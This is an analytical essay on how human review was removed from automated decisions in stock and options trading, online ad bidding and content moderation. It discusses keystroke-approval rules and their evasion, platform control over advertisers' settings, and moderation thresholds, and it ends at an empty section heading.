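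Multiplying the exchange's share by total volume gives about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and about 1.5 billion in 2009. Its volume fell by only about a tenth while the market nearly tripled, so most of the fall in its share came from growth in trading elsewhere. Much of that growth probably came from high-frequency trading, in which firms use computers to trade very rapidly for their own profit. By 2009, high-frequency trading accounted for about half of all trades in US securities markets.

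Rivals competed on more than speed. Many exchanges paid a rebate to traders whose waiting orders were filled and charged the other side a fee. About 32 "dark pools" let investors trade without showing their orders to the public, and handled 8 percent of US stock volume in September 2009. Brokers that matched customers' orders internally handled more than 17 percent. Another 13 percent went to NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange that the NYSE's parent company had owned since a 2006 merger, so the parent kept some of the business the NYSE lost. The Order Protection Rule also helped smaller exchanges, because it generally barred other markets from trading at a worse price than a smaller exchange's best automatic quote.

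Speed still mattered after 2007, but the exchange's average of 0.7 seconds was now slow for high-frequency traders, who by 2008 were completing transactions in three to seven milliseconds. For most orders, people no longer caused that delay. The human step probably explains why the exchange had to change, but explains less of why its share of trading fell to a quarter. The SEC presented its figures as an illustration of sweeping change and did not estimate how much each cause contributed to the loss.

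### Did trading get better without people?

Hendershott and Moulton could test the effect of the Hybrid Market more directly because the NYSE introduced it for different stocks on different days. They randomly chose 50 NYSE stocks from each tenth of the market by company size, 500 in all, and paired each with a Nasdaq stock of similar company value and share price. The Hybrid Market did not apply to the Nasdaq stocks, so it was the likely cause of any new difference between the pairs. They compared the 20 trading days before each NYSE stock switched with the 20 after, and later extended the analysis to a full year.

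Their main measure of trading cost was the effective spread. If P is the price somebody pays for a share and M is the midpoint between the best advertised buying and selling prices, the effective spread on the purchase is

2(P − M)/M

If the best prices are $39.99 and $40.01, the midpoint is $40.00, and a buyer who pays $40.01 faces an effective spread of 0.05 percent, or 5 basis points. The effective spread is twice the one-cent difference between the price paid and the midpoint, as a percentage of the midpoint, so it measures the cost of buying and later selling again.

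In all but the smallest fifth of companies, the Hybrid Market raised effective spreads by 0.53 basis points relative to the Nasdaq stocks, from an average of 5.56. That is almost 10 percent, but only about 53 cents for somebody who buys and then sells $10,000 of shares. Spreads for the smallest companies showed no clear change. In return, average execution time fell from about seven seconds to two for the largest companies, and from 37 seconds to 16 for the smallest.

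The exchange, by contrast, reported early on that the spread, the gap between the best advertised prices, had narrowed from 16.23 to 14.16 basis points in its first 109 stocks, but that comparison had no control group. Over the full year that Hendershott and Moulton studied, NYSE spreads fell, but by less than those of the matched Nasdaq stocks. Trading became cheaper for investors, but it would probably have become cheaper still if the floor had kept its role.

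To find out why, the economists split the effective spread into two parts. If M₅ is the midpoint five minutes after the purchase, then

2(P − M)/M = 2(M₅ − M)/M + 2(P − M₅)/M

The first part on the right is the price impact, and the second is roughly the seller's profit. If the midpoint in the example rises from $40.00 to $40.008, four of the five basis points are price impact, which suggests that the buyer knew something the seller did not. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and dealers widen their spreads to cover the losses it causes.

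Before the change, trades between people on the floor had less price impact than purely electronic ones, but afterwards they had more. Floor traders dealt with one another every day, and a broker who took advantage of a specialist could expect worse treatment next time. Hendershott and Moulton interpret the reversal as a breakdown of the cooperation this encouraged. Trades between people on the floor made up less than 2 percent of volume, but electronic trades also became more costly, and their price impact rose over the full year.

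Specialists and brokers on the floor could exploit other investors by acting last, after seeing their orders, and trading against them when it suited. The Hybrid Market made this harder. Even so, the overall result suggests that the people on the floor were still lowering trading costs for investors when the exchange stopped routing most trades through them. This counts against the assumption that organisations remove people only once machines do the job better.

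In a 2007 draft, Hendershott and Moulton found that the Hybrid Market increased "transitory volatility", meaning price swings that soon reverse. The published version, *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (2011), instead found that the Hybrid Market made prices less noisy and more efficient. Both versions found that trading immediately had become more expensive.

The two findings concern different quantities, price range and noise. The draft relied mainly on the gap between a stock's highest and lowest trading prices within five minutes, which widened by 1.25 basis points more than it did on Nasdaq. That gap grows when a price jumps and falls back, but also when real news moves the price or when one large order trades at several prices in succession. Noise is the part of a price that the available information does not justify. A specialist who takes ten seconds to complete a trade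 also delays what other investors could learn from it, so faster execution can reduce noise even while trades spread over a wider range.

The draft's other tests had already given less reason for concern. A measure of volatility based on the midpoint, rather than on the prices of individual trades, hardly changed in the first weeks. The economists also compared price changes over short and longer periods, using the ratio

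6 × (variance of five-minute returns)/(variance of 30-minute returns)

This equals 1 if successive price changes are unrelated and exceeds 1 if they tend to reverse. It did not change significantly. The 2011 article is the later, published version, so its more favourable finding on noise should count for more than the draft's warning about volatility.

Hendershott and Moulton thought that institutions running complicated strategies might find the speed worth the extra cost, but that small investors were probably worse off, since they have little use for saving a few seconds.

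An earlier change at the same exchange had a better result. Hendershott reports in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity* that trading costs fell for large companies when software took over updating advertised prices in 2003. The specialist still executed trades after that change, whereas the Hybrid Market automated execution and removed the moment when floor traders could offer a better price.

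### What stayed manual

The exchange still used people where there was time for them. In 2007, specialists ran the auctions that opened and closed each trading day, at fixed times when buyers and sellers expected to wait. The Hybrid Market also left out 43 stocks that traded in lots of ten shares, including Berkshire Hathaway, whose shares cost about $100,000 each. This suggests that software took over ordinary trades because people had become too slow and expensive, not because they were worse at setting prices.

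People also took over when prices moved fast. Each stock had "liquidity replenishment points", price limits at which automatic execution stopped and the specialist stepped in. This was a hurried form of exception review, because automatic trading usually resumed by itself after five or ten seconds at most, whether or not the specialist had done anything. A person had to act before it could restart only if the waiting buy and sell orders overlapped. Automatic execution was available 98.9 percent of the time just after the introduction, and in February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits further.

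Pastina and Labovitz argue that people on the floor have since been valuable because they noticed when algorithms went wrong, including during the 2010 "flash crash", but the two don't describe a specific intervention. The specialists became "designated market makers" in 2008 and were required to quote competitive prices.

Deciding to make a trade is separate from carrying it out, and the decision is automated to very different degrees. The SEC's *The Speed of the Equity Markets* (2013) reported that most market participants used algorithms, directly or through a broker, to carry out their trades. A fund manager may still decide to buy half a million shares and leave the timing, the size of each order and the choice of market to software. High-frequency firms also leave the choice of individual trades to software, while people set its strategy and limits. In 2025–26, AI models are used at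 both ends of this range, from assistants that summarise company reports for an analyst to systems that choose positions themselves. It is hard to tell from market data how many of those systems need a person's approval, because an order looks the same to an exchange whether a manager or a model chose it.

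## Did rules requiring a human keystroke hold?

Rules requiring a human keystroke lasted three to five years at three US options exchanges, but they never ensured that a person thought about each order. These manual-input rules required a human action before a computer-generated order could enter an exchange's electronic system. They are the closest historical test of a rule confining software to advice, although their purpose was to protect the exchanges' own dealers from customers with faster computers.

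### The machine that typed

In 1987, Nasdaq had no trading floor, and traders typed their orders into a terminal. Thomas Peterffy, a trader who had worked out how to price options by computer, wanted to avoid typing. His engineers wired a Nasdaq terminal to their own computer, which then chose and sent trades without a person approving them.

Peterffy told NPR's David Kestenbaum that a senior Nasdaq official came to see how the firm was trading so much and found a single terminal attached to a computer. The official later called and gave the firm a week to start entering all orders through the keyboard. Peterffy's engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that pressed the keys. According to NHPR's *A Father Of High-Speed Trading Thinks We Should Slow Down*, the machine satisfied Nasdaq's rules, and on busy days it typed so fast that it sounded like a machine gun.

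This is Peterffy's account, told about 25 years later. If it is accurate, Nasdaq had specified how an order must enter the terminal but not who must press the keys. The typing machine added a physical step but no judgement, and the computer still chose the trades. In the 1990s, exchanges began to let traders connect their computers directly. Peterffy's company, Interactive Brokers, later became the most persistent opponent of the options exchanges' manual-input rules.

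### Whom did the rules protect?

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Dealers called market makers post prices at which they will trade options, and must update them whenever the share price moves. Suppose a market maker offers an option for $2.10 a share, and the share price jumps, making the option worth $2.30. A customer whose computer detects the change before the market maker updates the price can buy ten contracts, each covering 100 shares, and gain $200 at the market maker's expense.

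In 1999, the International Securities Exchange (ISE), which was preparing to open as a fully electronic options market, proposed Rule 717(f). The rule barred members from entering orders "created and communicated electronically without manual input". Somebody had to type the terms of the order into a screen, or select a displayed order to trade against. Market makers' own systems could still react to price changes without a person at the keyboard. *Application for Registration as a National Securities Exchange* (David Battan, 1999) quotes the exchange's fear that customers' automatic systems would trade against market makers' quotes before the market makers' systems could react to a new share price.

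When the SEC (2000) approved ISE in February 2000, it shared critics' concern that the rule would inhibit competition. It accepted the rule anyway because ISE depended on its market makers and already gave customers' orders priority over theirs. The approved version let a customer's software improve on the best available price and wait for someone to accept the order, but not trade immediately at a market maker's outdated price.

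Three older exchanges followed in September 2000. The Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE) adopted Rule 6.8A, which covered only orders that qualified for automatic execution. A computer-generated order could still reach the trading floor by telephone or through a broker's own network, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000). The Pacific Exchange let computer-generated orders into its electronic system if they were labeled "CG", but sent them to a floor broker, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2000). The Philadelphia Stock Exchange barred computer-generated orders from its electronic order system.

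None of these exchanges was trying to improve customers' decisions. Peterffy and Battan (2002) argued in *Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution*, a paper for SEC hearings, that the rules slowed customers down to compensate market makers, who had to let a customer offering the same price trade first. They thought full automation would remove the profits dealers made from delay, so exchanges were being asked "to spend money in order to lose money". This helps explain why the exchanges added a human step just as technology was making it unnecessary. Review usually comes under pressure because waiting costs money, but here the firms that wanted the rule profited from the wait.

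### How much human involvement is enough?

Battan, the general counsel of Interactive Brokers, had a commercial interest in the dispute. The company's brokerage customers traded by computer, and its affiliate Timber Hill traded options for its own profit. As a market maker, Timber Hill got some protection from the rules, but it relied on advanced technology and stood to gain if slower market makers lost their protection.

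In the 1999 letter, Battan warned that ISE's rule would encourage people to add pointless manual steps, which might introduce mistakes, and that brokers would find it very hard to check whether internet customers had entered their orders by hand. Battan also wrote that, to the firm's knowledge, the rule was the first of its kind on any exchange. However, Nasdaq had told the firm's founder to use the keyboard twelve years earlier.

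Supporters of the rules also expected evasion. Susquehanna Investment Group, a trading firm that backed CBOE's rule, warned before its approval that professional traders would have somebody press a key so that a computer's order would count as manual. In November 2000, two months after the rule's approval, CBOE proposed to treat an order as electronic even if it involved "minimal human intervention". CBOE said in the proposal that traders had already got round other exchanges' rules by having people press keys. CBOE and Susquehanna both wanted a stricter rule, so their evidence that the existing one was weak is more persuasive than the same complaint from Interactive Brokers.

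CBOE had considered banning orders that a trader released with one keystroke, but concluded that traders would respond by using two keystrokes or touching a screen. It therefore left "minimal" undefined and offered to advise members on particular cases.

Battan (2001), in *Proposed Rule Change by the Chicago Board Options Exchange*, argued that no one could enforce a rule requiring a human keystroke. Software could imitate a person typing by adding random delays of less than a second between keystrokes, and the broker would receive the same data either way. If a broker learned to detect one trick, customers would program another. Battan also feared that CBOE's advice would depend on how much money a broker's customers were making from its market makers.

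Even a broker who could watch the customer would have had trouble applying the rule. Battan described one trader who presses a key "unthinkingly" to release whatever the software has produced, and another who considers each suggested order and presses a single key to send or delete it. A third might read the software's orders aloud to a voice-recognition program, and a fourth might have a computer telephone the broker and read them out. The table applies CBOE's rule and its proposed change to the simpler cases.

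| How the order leaves the customer | CBOE's rule from September 2000 | CBOE's proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends it directly | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Software imitates a person typing | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Forbidden, but hard to detect |
| A person presses a key without reading the order | Allowed in practice | Probably forbidden |
| A person considers the order, then presses the same key | Allowed | Unclear |

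Requiring more keystrokes would not ensure that a person had thought about the order. A bored clerk can press ten keys without thinking about an order that an expert might study for a minute before pressing one. An employer could tell the two apart by planting errors in the orders, but an exchange could hardly test its customers this way, and it had no interest in saving them from bad trades. A similar problem later arose in European law over decisions that people base on a computer's score.

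CBOE apparently never adopted its 2000 proposal that a single keystroke should not be enough. In September 2002, it told members in *Electronically Generated and Communicated Orders* (2002) that they would break the rule if a computer generated an order and sent it without any manual intervention, "however minimal", immediately beforehand. This implies that a single keystroke was enough. The full text of the rule, which CBOE later deleted, contains no clause about minimal intervention. A trader could comply by approving every order unread.

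### Why did the exchanges drop them?

In May 2003 the Philadelphia exchange proposed abolishing its rule, and the two trading firms again took opposite sides. Susquehanna complained about "queue-trading", in which software spots an error or delay in a market maker's quote and places an order on the screen, ready for someone to send with one keystroke. The firm wanted regulators to classify such orders as electronic. Battan (2003), in *Proposed Rule Change by the Philadelphia Stock Exchange*, answered that checking for at least one keystroke wasted compliance staff's time. He also pointed out that market makers could update their own quotes by computer without human involvement.

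Susquehanna's opposition suggests that the keystroke still had some effect. Pressing a key takes a moment, even for someone who does it without thinking, and a market maker's software may correct its price in that time. Neither side gave figures for how many orders the rule stopped or how long it delayed the rest. But if traders could have evaded the rule without any drawback, the two firms would have had little reason to keep fighting over it. So a keystroke could give market makers some protection without ensuring that anyone reviewed the trade.

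The Philadelphia Stock Exchange's own motive was mostly commercial. In its reply to Susquehanna, it described the repeal as a way to attract computer-generated orders, which it expected to become more common. ISE was now competing with the trading floors, and another electronic market, the Boston Options Exchange, was about to open. Philadelphia had also improved its systems for updating quotes and executing orders, and it thought this had narrowed any advantage customers had over its dealers. Susquehanna thought some of these improvements increased the dealers' exposure.

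In October, the SEC sided with the exchange in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2003). It expected faster trading and narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and told the exchange to watch whether the change made it harder for dealers to manage risk.

ISE gave up its rule in two steps. From August 2004, it let computers send orders to trade at the market price, and limit orders that had to execute at once or be cancelled. A customer would use such orders to exploit an outdated quote, the danger ISE had cited in 1999. ISE kept restrictions on orders that could wait in its system for someone to accept them, so the requirement for manual input survived, but mainly for a different purpose. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2004), ISE wanted to stop other members from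 acting as market makers without accepting a market maker's duties.

At the end of December 2004, CBOE filed to delete its rule, and the repeal took effect in January 2005. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005) includes CBOE's explanation that its market makers had lacked protection against a sudden rush of orders when it adopted the rule, but could now manage their exposure quickly enough without it. CBOE classed the filing as "non-controversial" and reported that it had neither sought nor received comments beforehand. The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait.

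ISE followed on 16 March 2005, also with a "non-controversial" filing and no comments beforehand. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005), the exchange called its remaining restriction unnecessary and pointed to the repeals in Philadelphia and Chicago. On 1 April, ISE told members in *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005) that they could enter such orders without restriction. That same year, the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which favoured automatic quotes in the stock market.

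Some direct limits on speed outlasted the keystroke rule. Philadelphia kept a rule against entering several orders within 15 seconds for the same owner in options on the same share. CBOE's repeal filing extended a similar limit on electronic orders from options market makers for nine months. An exchange can check compliance with such a limit from its own records, without knowing whether a person was present. Competition could weaken these limits too, and ISE had already dropped its 15-second rule by July 2003. Peterffy later came to favour rules that slow trading, and told Kestenbaum that saving three milliseconds on an order has "absolutely no social value".

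### How close is the parallel to advisory AI?

The exchanges' rules show most clearly that requiring a human action is different from requiring human judgement. An advisory restriction that requires only a click would have the same weakness. Unlike the exchanges, a company that runs an AI system controls the screen where people approve recommendations, so it can record how long they look and run the same test. But a company that would rather skip the review is in much the same position as the brokers, who had to enforce a rule that was bad for their business.

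The record is less informative about how long a restriction meant to protect the public would last, because the exchanges wrote these rules themselves to benefit their market makers. The SEC allowed the rules with some reluctance but never required them. An exchange could therefore apply to drop its rule as soon as it expected to gain more from automated customers than from protecting its market makers. A company could not abandon a restriction imposed by law so easily. But market makers had an obvious financial reason to defend the keystroke rules, whereas the public may not notice when a company stops reviewing an AI system's recommendations.

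CBOE justified its repeal by arguing that automatic protections had made the human step unnecessary, and an AI developer might say the same once it had software to monitor its systems. CBOE's market makers would have lost their own money if their protections had failed, so the lack of recorded opposition in 2005 is some evidence that those protections worked. A developer's decision to rely on automatic monitoring would be weaker evidence that the monitoring worked if other people would bear most of the harm from a failure.

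## How did advertisers hand bidding to software?

Advertisers handed bidding to software by giving it increasingly broad instructions. At first they set a price for each click, then a target for the average cost of a sale, and later they let the software choose the audience and write parts of the ad. They never approved individual bids, because an online auction ends before a person could read one, so there was no human step in each transaction to remove, as there had been at the New York Stock Exchange. Automation instead changed who chose the settings, and the companies that sold the ads also advised on them.

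### From page load to ad

When somebody opens a news site that sells ad space through real-time bidding, the site's software sends an ad exchange a description of the page and the ad space for sale, along with its data about the visitor. The exchange forwards this to advertisers' bidding programs, which typically have about 100 milliseconds to reply with a price. The exchange then picks a winner, and the visitor's browser loads that ad. Google's search ads need fewer messages because Google itself runs the auction, holds the advertisers' instructions and predicts how likely a click is.

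In both cases, a sensible bid depends on what it is worth to show the ad:

value of showing the ad = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a sale × value of a sale

Suppose a shop makes $40 on each pair of running shoes before advertising costs. If a visitor has a 2 percent chance of clicking its ad, and 3 percent of people who click buy a pair, showing the ad is worth 2.4 cents. Paying a person to approve each bid would cost far more than that, even without the deadline.

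An advertiser who pays only for clicks needs to know what each click is worth. For this visitor, it is $1.20. Suppose the shop can buy 1,000 clicks from people searching for running shoes, at 60 cents each. Half the clicks come from people who are ready to buy, and 3 percent of those lead to a sale. The other half come from people who are browsing, and 1 percent of those lead to a sale. A person setting one bid for all these searches sees an average sale rate of 2 percent and bids 80 cents. Software that can tell the two groups apart bids $1.20 for the first and 40 cents for the second, so it wins only the first group's clicks.

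| Bidding method | Clicks | Ad cost | Pairs sold | Profit after ad cost | Ad cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bid of 80 cents | 1,000 | $600 | 20 | $200 | $30 |
| Bids of $1.20 and 40 cents | 500 | $300 | 15 | $300 | $20 |

The software earns the shop another $100 by using details that are available only at the time of the search. It also halves what the shop pays Google, so better bidding can hurt the company running the auction.

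### From prices to targets

Under manual cost-per-click (CPC) bidding, the advertiser sets a maximum price per click, and Google applies that limit in every matching auction. Google introduced Enhanced CPC in 2010, according to PPC Land's *Google to sunset Enhanced CPC for Search and Display Ads*. This option let software adjust the advertiser's bid for each auction. Google's *About Enhanced CPC (ECPC)* describes the aim as more conversions (sales or other actions the advertiser wants) at about the same cost per conversion as manual bidding. Google later called Enhanced CPC its first "Smart Bidding" strategy in an email reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Saying Goodbye To Enhanced CPC In March 2025* (2024).

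Under other Smart Bidding strategies, advertisers no longer set a price per click. With Target CPA, the advertiser sets the average cost it wants per conversion, and with Target ROAS, the sales value it wants for each dollar of advertising. Google's software then sets every bid. Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, runs one campaign across search, YouTube and Google's other advertising space, and the software divides the budget among them.

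AI Max extends automation to the searches an ad appears on and the wording of the ad. Brandon Ervin, a product director at Google, announced in April 2026 that AI Max was leaving its test phase. *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) describes its three main features, which match ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, rewrite the ad's text, and choose which page of the advertiser's website a click leads to. The advertiser can still name brands and places to include or avoid and give guidelines for the text.

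Advertisers can misunderstand a target more easily than a maximum price. Until August 2026, a campaign with a small budget and a target of $10 per sale might pay only $5 per sale, and many advertisers treated the target as an upper limit. Google warned in *Changes to target based bid strategies* that from 17 August such a campaign would move closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. If the campaign spends $100 a day and moves all the way to its target, it gets ten sales instead of twenty. Google still collects $100 from this advertiser, but it can sell the clicks the campaign no longer buys to somebody else.

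Google wanted to make results more predictable by keeping them near advertisers' targets. Under the old system, results could worsen unexpectedly when an advertiser raised its budget. Google notified affected advertisers and offered a tool for resetting targets from 6 July. But the change did not help campaigns that were doing worse than their targets. *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's ads liaison, Ginny Marvin, confirmed this for a campaign paying $125 per sale against a target of $100.

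### Advice that applies itself

Google's recommendations to advertisers are much closer to an advisory system than its bidding is. Google's software might suggest new keywords, another bidding strategy or a bigger budget, and at first these changes took effect only when the advertiser clicked to apply them.

Ad text was an early exception. In a 2017 test, Google wrote new versions of some advertisers' ads and added them to their accounts, promising 5 to 15 percent better performance, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Now Testing Ads Added By AdWords* (2017). The following year, it gave advertisers 14 days to review suggested ads and object before the ads went live automatically, according to an email reproduced in Beanstalk's *Google To Auto-Generate AdWords Ads For You*. Adalysis' *How Google’s Automated Ad Suggestions Are Performing* (2018) reports that Google had switched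 this on by default. Microsoft left its equivalent off by default, according to Practical Ecommerce.

This is level 6 on the engineering scale of automation, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Advertisers had two weeks, which is ample time to read an ad, so the reason for the arrangement was their limited attention, not the 100-millisecond limit on bids.

Google also gives each account an "optimization score" from 0 to 100 percent, and shows how many points each recommendation would add. Google's *About optimization score* states that an advertiser can reach 100 percent by either applying or dismissing each recommendation. Rejecting advice therefore doesn't have to lower the score, but ignoring it keeps the score below 100 percent, and dismissed recommendations can come back. Search Engine Land's *The truth about Google Ads recommendations (and auto-apply)*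 describes clients emailing their agencies to ask why the score is falling. An agency that rejects poor advice may therefore have to explain its decision to a client who sees only the score.

In April 2021, Google began to let advertisers have recommendations applied automatically. In *Optimize your campaigns more efficiently*, Acosta (2021) explained for Google that many customers found reviewing and implementing recommendations time-consuming. Advertisers had to switch the feature on and could choose from more than 17 types of recommendation. Google cited Titan Growth, an agency, as a satisfied customer that saved two to three hours a week for each marketer. In September 2022, Google added two bundles with the applicable types already selected (*Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations*, Google, 2022).

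The feature can change bidding strategies and cost targets, use broader keywords, and show ads on partner sites, according to Google's *About applying recommendations automatically*. Advertisers can see and dismiss upcoming changes in a queue, and a history page records the changes the software has made. An advertiser who never opens the queue no longer approves each change and reads about it only afterwards, if at all.

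Google does not let the feature raise budgets, but a campaign that spends only $60 of its $100 daily budget can still spend more if the software raises its cost target or widens its audience. On 26 January 2026, Google stopped using the feature to suggest or apply new "responsive" search ads, in which software combines headlines and descriptions.

### Which controls have gone?

Advertisers can still set Google search bids by hand. Over the past two years, the platforms have mostly withdrawn options between manual and automated bidding, and limits on their software.

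| Date | Platform | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to March 2025 | Google | Withdrew Enhanced CPC for Search and Display, first from new campaigns and then from existing ones |
| 21 January 2025 | Meta | Removed detailed targeting exclusions, which kept ads from chosen groups |
| 16 October 2025 | Meta | Began by default to allow up to 5 percent of a budget to go to each placement the advertiser had excluded |
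| 19 May 2026 | Meta | Finished closing its older Advantage+ shopping and app campaigns to new work and edits, in favour of a unified version |
| September 2026 | Google | Began moving campaigns with certain older automatic features to AI Max |
| 1 October 2026 | Microsoft | Removed the maximum price per click from new campaigns outside shared bidding "portfolios" |
| From February 2027 | Google | Plans to move Dynamic Search Ads, which build ads from an advertiser's website, to AI Max |

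Google's *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)* explains that when Enhanced CPC ended, campaigns whose owners took no action went back to manual bidding rather than being forced into automation. Until about January 2026, advertisers had to choose Manual CPC from a section marked "not recommended", but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Manual CPC Bid Selection Streamlined* (2026) reports that Google then moved it to the main menu. Making manual bidding easier to find suggests that Google was not determined to abolish it.

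The move to AI Max gave advertisers less choice. KampaignLab's *AI Max Is Now the Default for Some Google Search Campaigns* (2026) reports that advertisers could not opt out of the September migration. Google chose campaigns that already used some automation, and Ervin promised settings that would mirror the old ones. The new settings only partly did so for advertisers who had let Google generate ad text. These advertisers also got broader search matching by default, though allowing Google to write their ads did not mean they had agreed to show them to more people. Google postponed the change to Dynamic Search Ads from September to February after advertisers asked for more time.

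Advertisers now do much of their checking after their ads start running, when they may already have paid for the clicks. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You*, advises them to look for unwanted searches and review the text the software has generated.

The changes at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, weakened instructions about where ads must not appear. PPC Land observes that the 5 percent rule turned an exclusion into a preference. Meta justified removing detailed targeting exclusions by reporting 22 percent better performance without them. That average, even if right, does not help an advertiser who avoided a group for reasons other than performance.

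### Meta's plan to automate the whole ad

Meta's Advantage+ products automatically choose the audience, place the ads and divide the budget. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let businesses create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. A business would supply only a picture of its product and a budget.

By December 2026, Meta has most parts of the plan in place but has not announced that it is complete. In June it presented an "end-to-end" set of tools. Advertisers need to provide only context and guidance, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). In October it introduced AI agents that create and optimise campaigns (Engage, 2026, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*). It was still testing features that month, including better conversational guidance and analysis of which ads work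 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*).

Advertisers already use the existing tools on a very large scale. Meta (2026) told investors in July that Advantage+ was generating revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, a little under a third of Meta's advertising revenue. That rate was $60 billion in Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025 and about $20 billion at the end of 2024. Meta's description of the products it counts has varied, so some of the growth may come from a wider definition. More than 9 million small businesses were also using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, though using one tool does not mean handing over a whole campaign.

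### Whose profit does the software increase?

Google and Meta advise advertisers on how to spend money on their own platforms. Their interests often match their customers'. Rijo, a critic, accepts that a click that sells a product pays both sides and that several of Google's changes clearly do no harm. The running-shoe example shows how those interests can conflict. If the shop sets a target of $30 per sale, software that seeks as many sales as possible within the target can buy all 1,000 clicks. The shop then sells 20 pairs instead of 15, at an average of exactly $30 per sale. But the last five sales cost $300, or $60 each, and the shop makes only $40 on each before advertising costs. Its profit falls by $100, while Google's revenue doubles.

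The software has followed its instructions, and the shop could have set a target of $20. But to know to do that, the owner would need the cost of the *additional* sales, and an average of $30 looks profitable. So advice to raise a target or a budget can increase reported sales and reduce profit. Google also has a reason to recommend larger budgets alongside automation, since it warns advertisers that AI Max "won't be effective if campaigns are limited by budget".

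The platforms answer that automation improves results. Ervin reports that advertisers using all of AI Max get 7 percent more conversions, or conversion value, at a similar cost. This is Google's internal figure for non-retail advertisers, and it compares the full product with search matching alone, one of its three features, rather than with manual control. Meta told investors that Underneat, an Indian clothing brand that had set up its campaigns by hand, gained 13 percent more purchases after adopting Advantage+. This comparison is more relevant, but Meta chose the customer. Meta also credited new prediction models with a 15.7 percent rise in conversions on Facebook. Those models help decide which ad each person sees, so advertisers could benefit from them without giving up control of their settings.

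Their argument about time is stronger for small businesses. Acosta's other example, the health company Life Cykel, saved an average of 2.5 hours a week by applying recommendations automatically. If a shop owner values those hours at $40 each and spends $150 a week on ads, automatic changes could waste half the ad budget and still leave the owner $25 better off. A company that spends $150,000 a week would have good reason to pay someone to check the changes. Google also reported that Life Cykel's revenue grew by 329 percent, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much of that growth came from the recommendations.

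There is much less independent evidence. In August 2024, a US federal court found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in the text ads that accompany search results, and could raise the prices of those ads without meaningful pressure from competitors. Advertisers who dislike Google's advice therefore have few comparable alternatives. The court did not decide whether automated bidding produced better or worse results than manual bidding.

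Rising prices do not settle the question either. Meta's average ad price rose by 12 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and by 14 percent in the year to the third, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta attributed the earlier rise partly to better-performing ads, which advertisers would willingly pay more for, but software that bid too much would also raise prices. The growth of Advantage+ suggests that many businesses find it worthwhile. However, they judge it largely by Meta's own sales figures, which include some purchases that customers would have made anyway. An advertiser with enough sales can check by using automated campaigns in some randomly chosen regions and manual ones in others, then comparing profits in its own accounts. A small shop rarely has enough sales to tell a real difference from chance.

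## How did content moderation become mostly automatic?

Content moderation became mostly automatic when platforms let the software that flagged posts for reviewers remove the posts it flagged with the highest confidence, and then widened the range of posts it could remove. Unlike advertisers, who never approved individual bids, moderators decided individual cases. In March 2020 the largest platforms sent many of their moderators home within weeks, which gives unusually direct evidence of what the moderators contributed.

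### One score and two thresholds

A post comes up for moderation when a user reports it or a classifier flags it. The classifier, a program trained on earlier decisions, gives the post a score, for instance 90 out of 100 if about nine in ten similar posts broke the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. In the simplest version, this system removes posts that score above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one, and queues the rest for a reviewer.

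Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day. A classifier scores each one, and the platform removes or queues for review only those that score at least 60. Of these, 2,000 posts score 95 or more, and the rules allow 2 percent of them. Another 4,000 score from 80 to 94, with 12 percent allowed, and 6,000 score from 60 to 79, with 30 percent allowed. A reviewer needs 30 seconds for each post.

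| Score needed for automatic removal | Posts removed automatically | Allowed posts among them | Posts sent to a person | Reviewer hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic removal | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 100 |
| 95 | 2,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 83 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 520 | 6,000 | 50 |
| 60 | 12,000 | 2,320 | 0 | 0 |

With no automatic removal, the software only advises. At a threshold of 60 it makes every decision, although nobody has retrained it and it gives each post the same score as before. Lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 saves 33 hours of work a day but removes 480 more posts that the rules allow. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do, but the platform saves on wages while its users lose their posts. The table also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which overstates their accuracy.

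The share of decisions made automatically can grow even if nobody changes the threshold. Meta says a new classifier starts with low confidence and becomes more accurate by learning from thousands of reviewers' decisions. As its confidence grows, more posts score above 95, so the reviewers are gradually training the software to work without them. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), by August 2020 the software could remove a post when it was "near-certain" of a violation. It ranked less certain cases for reviewers by how harmful they were, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules.

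### Why not wait for a person?

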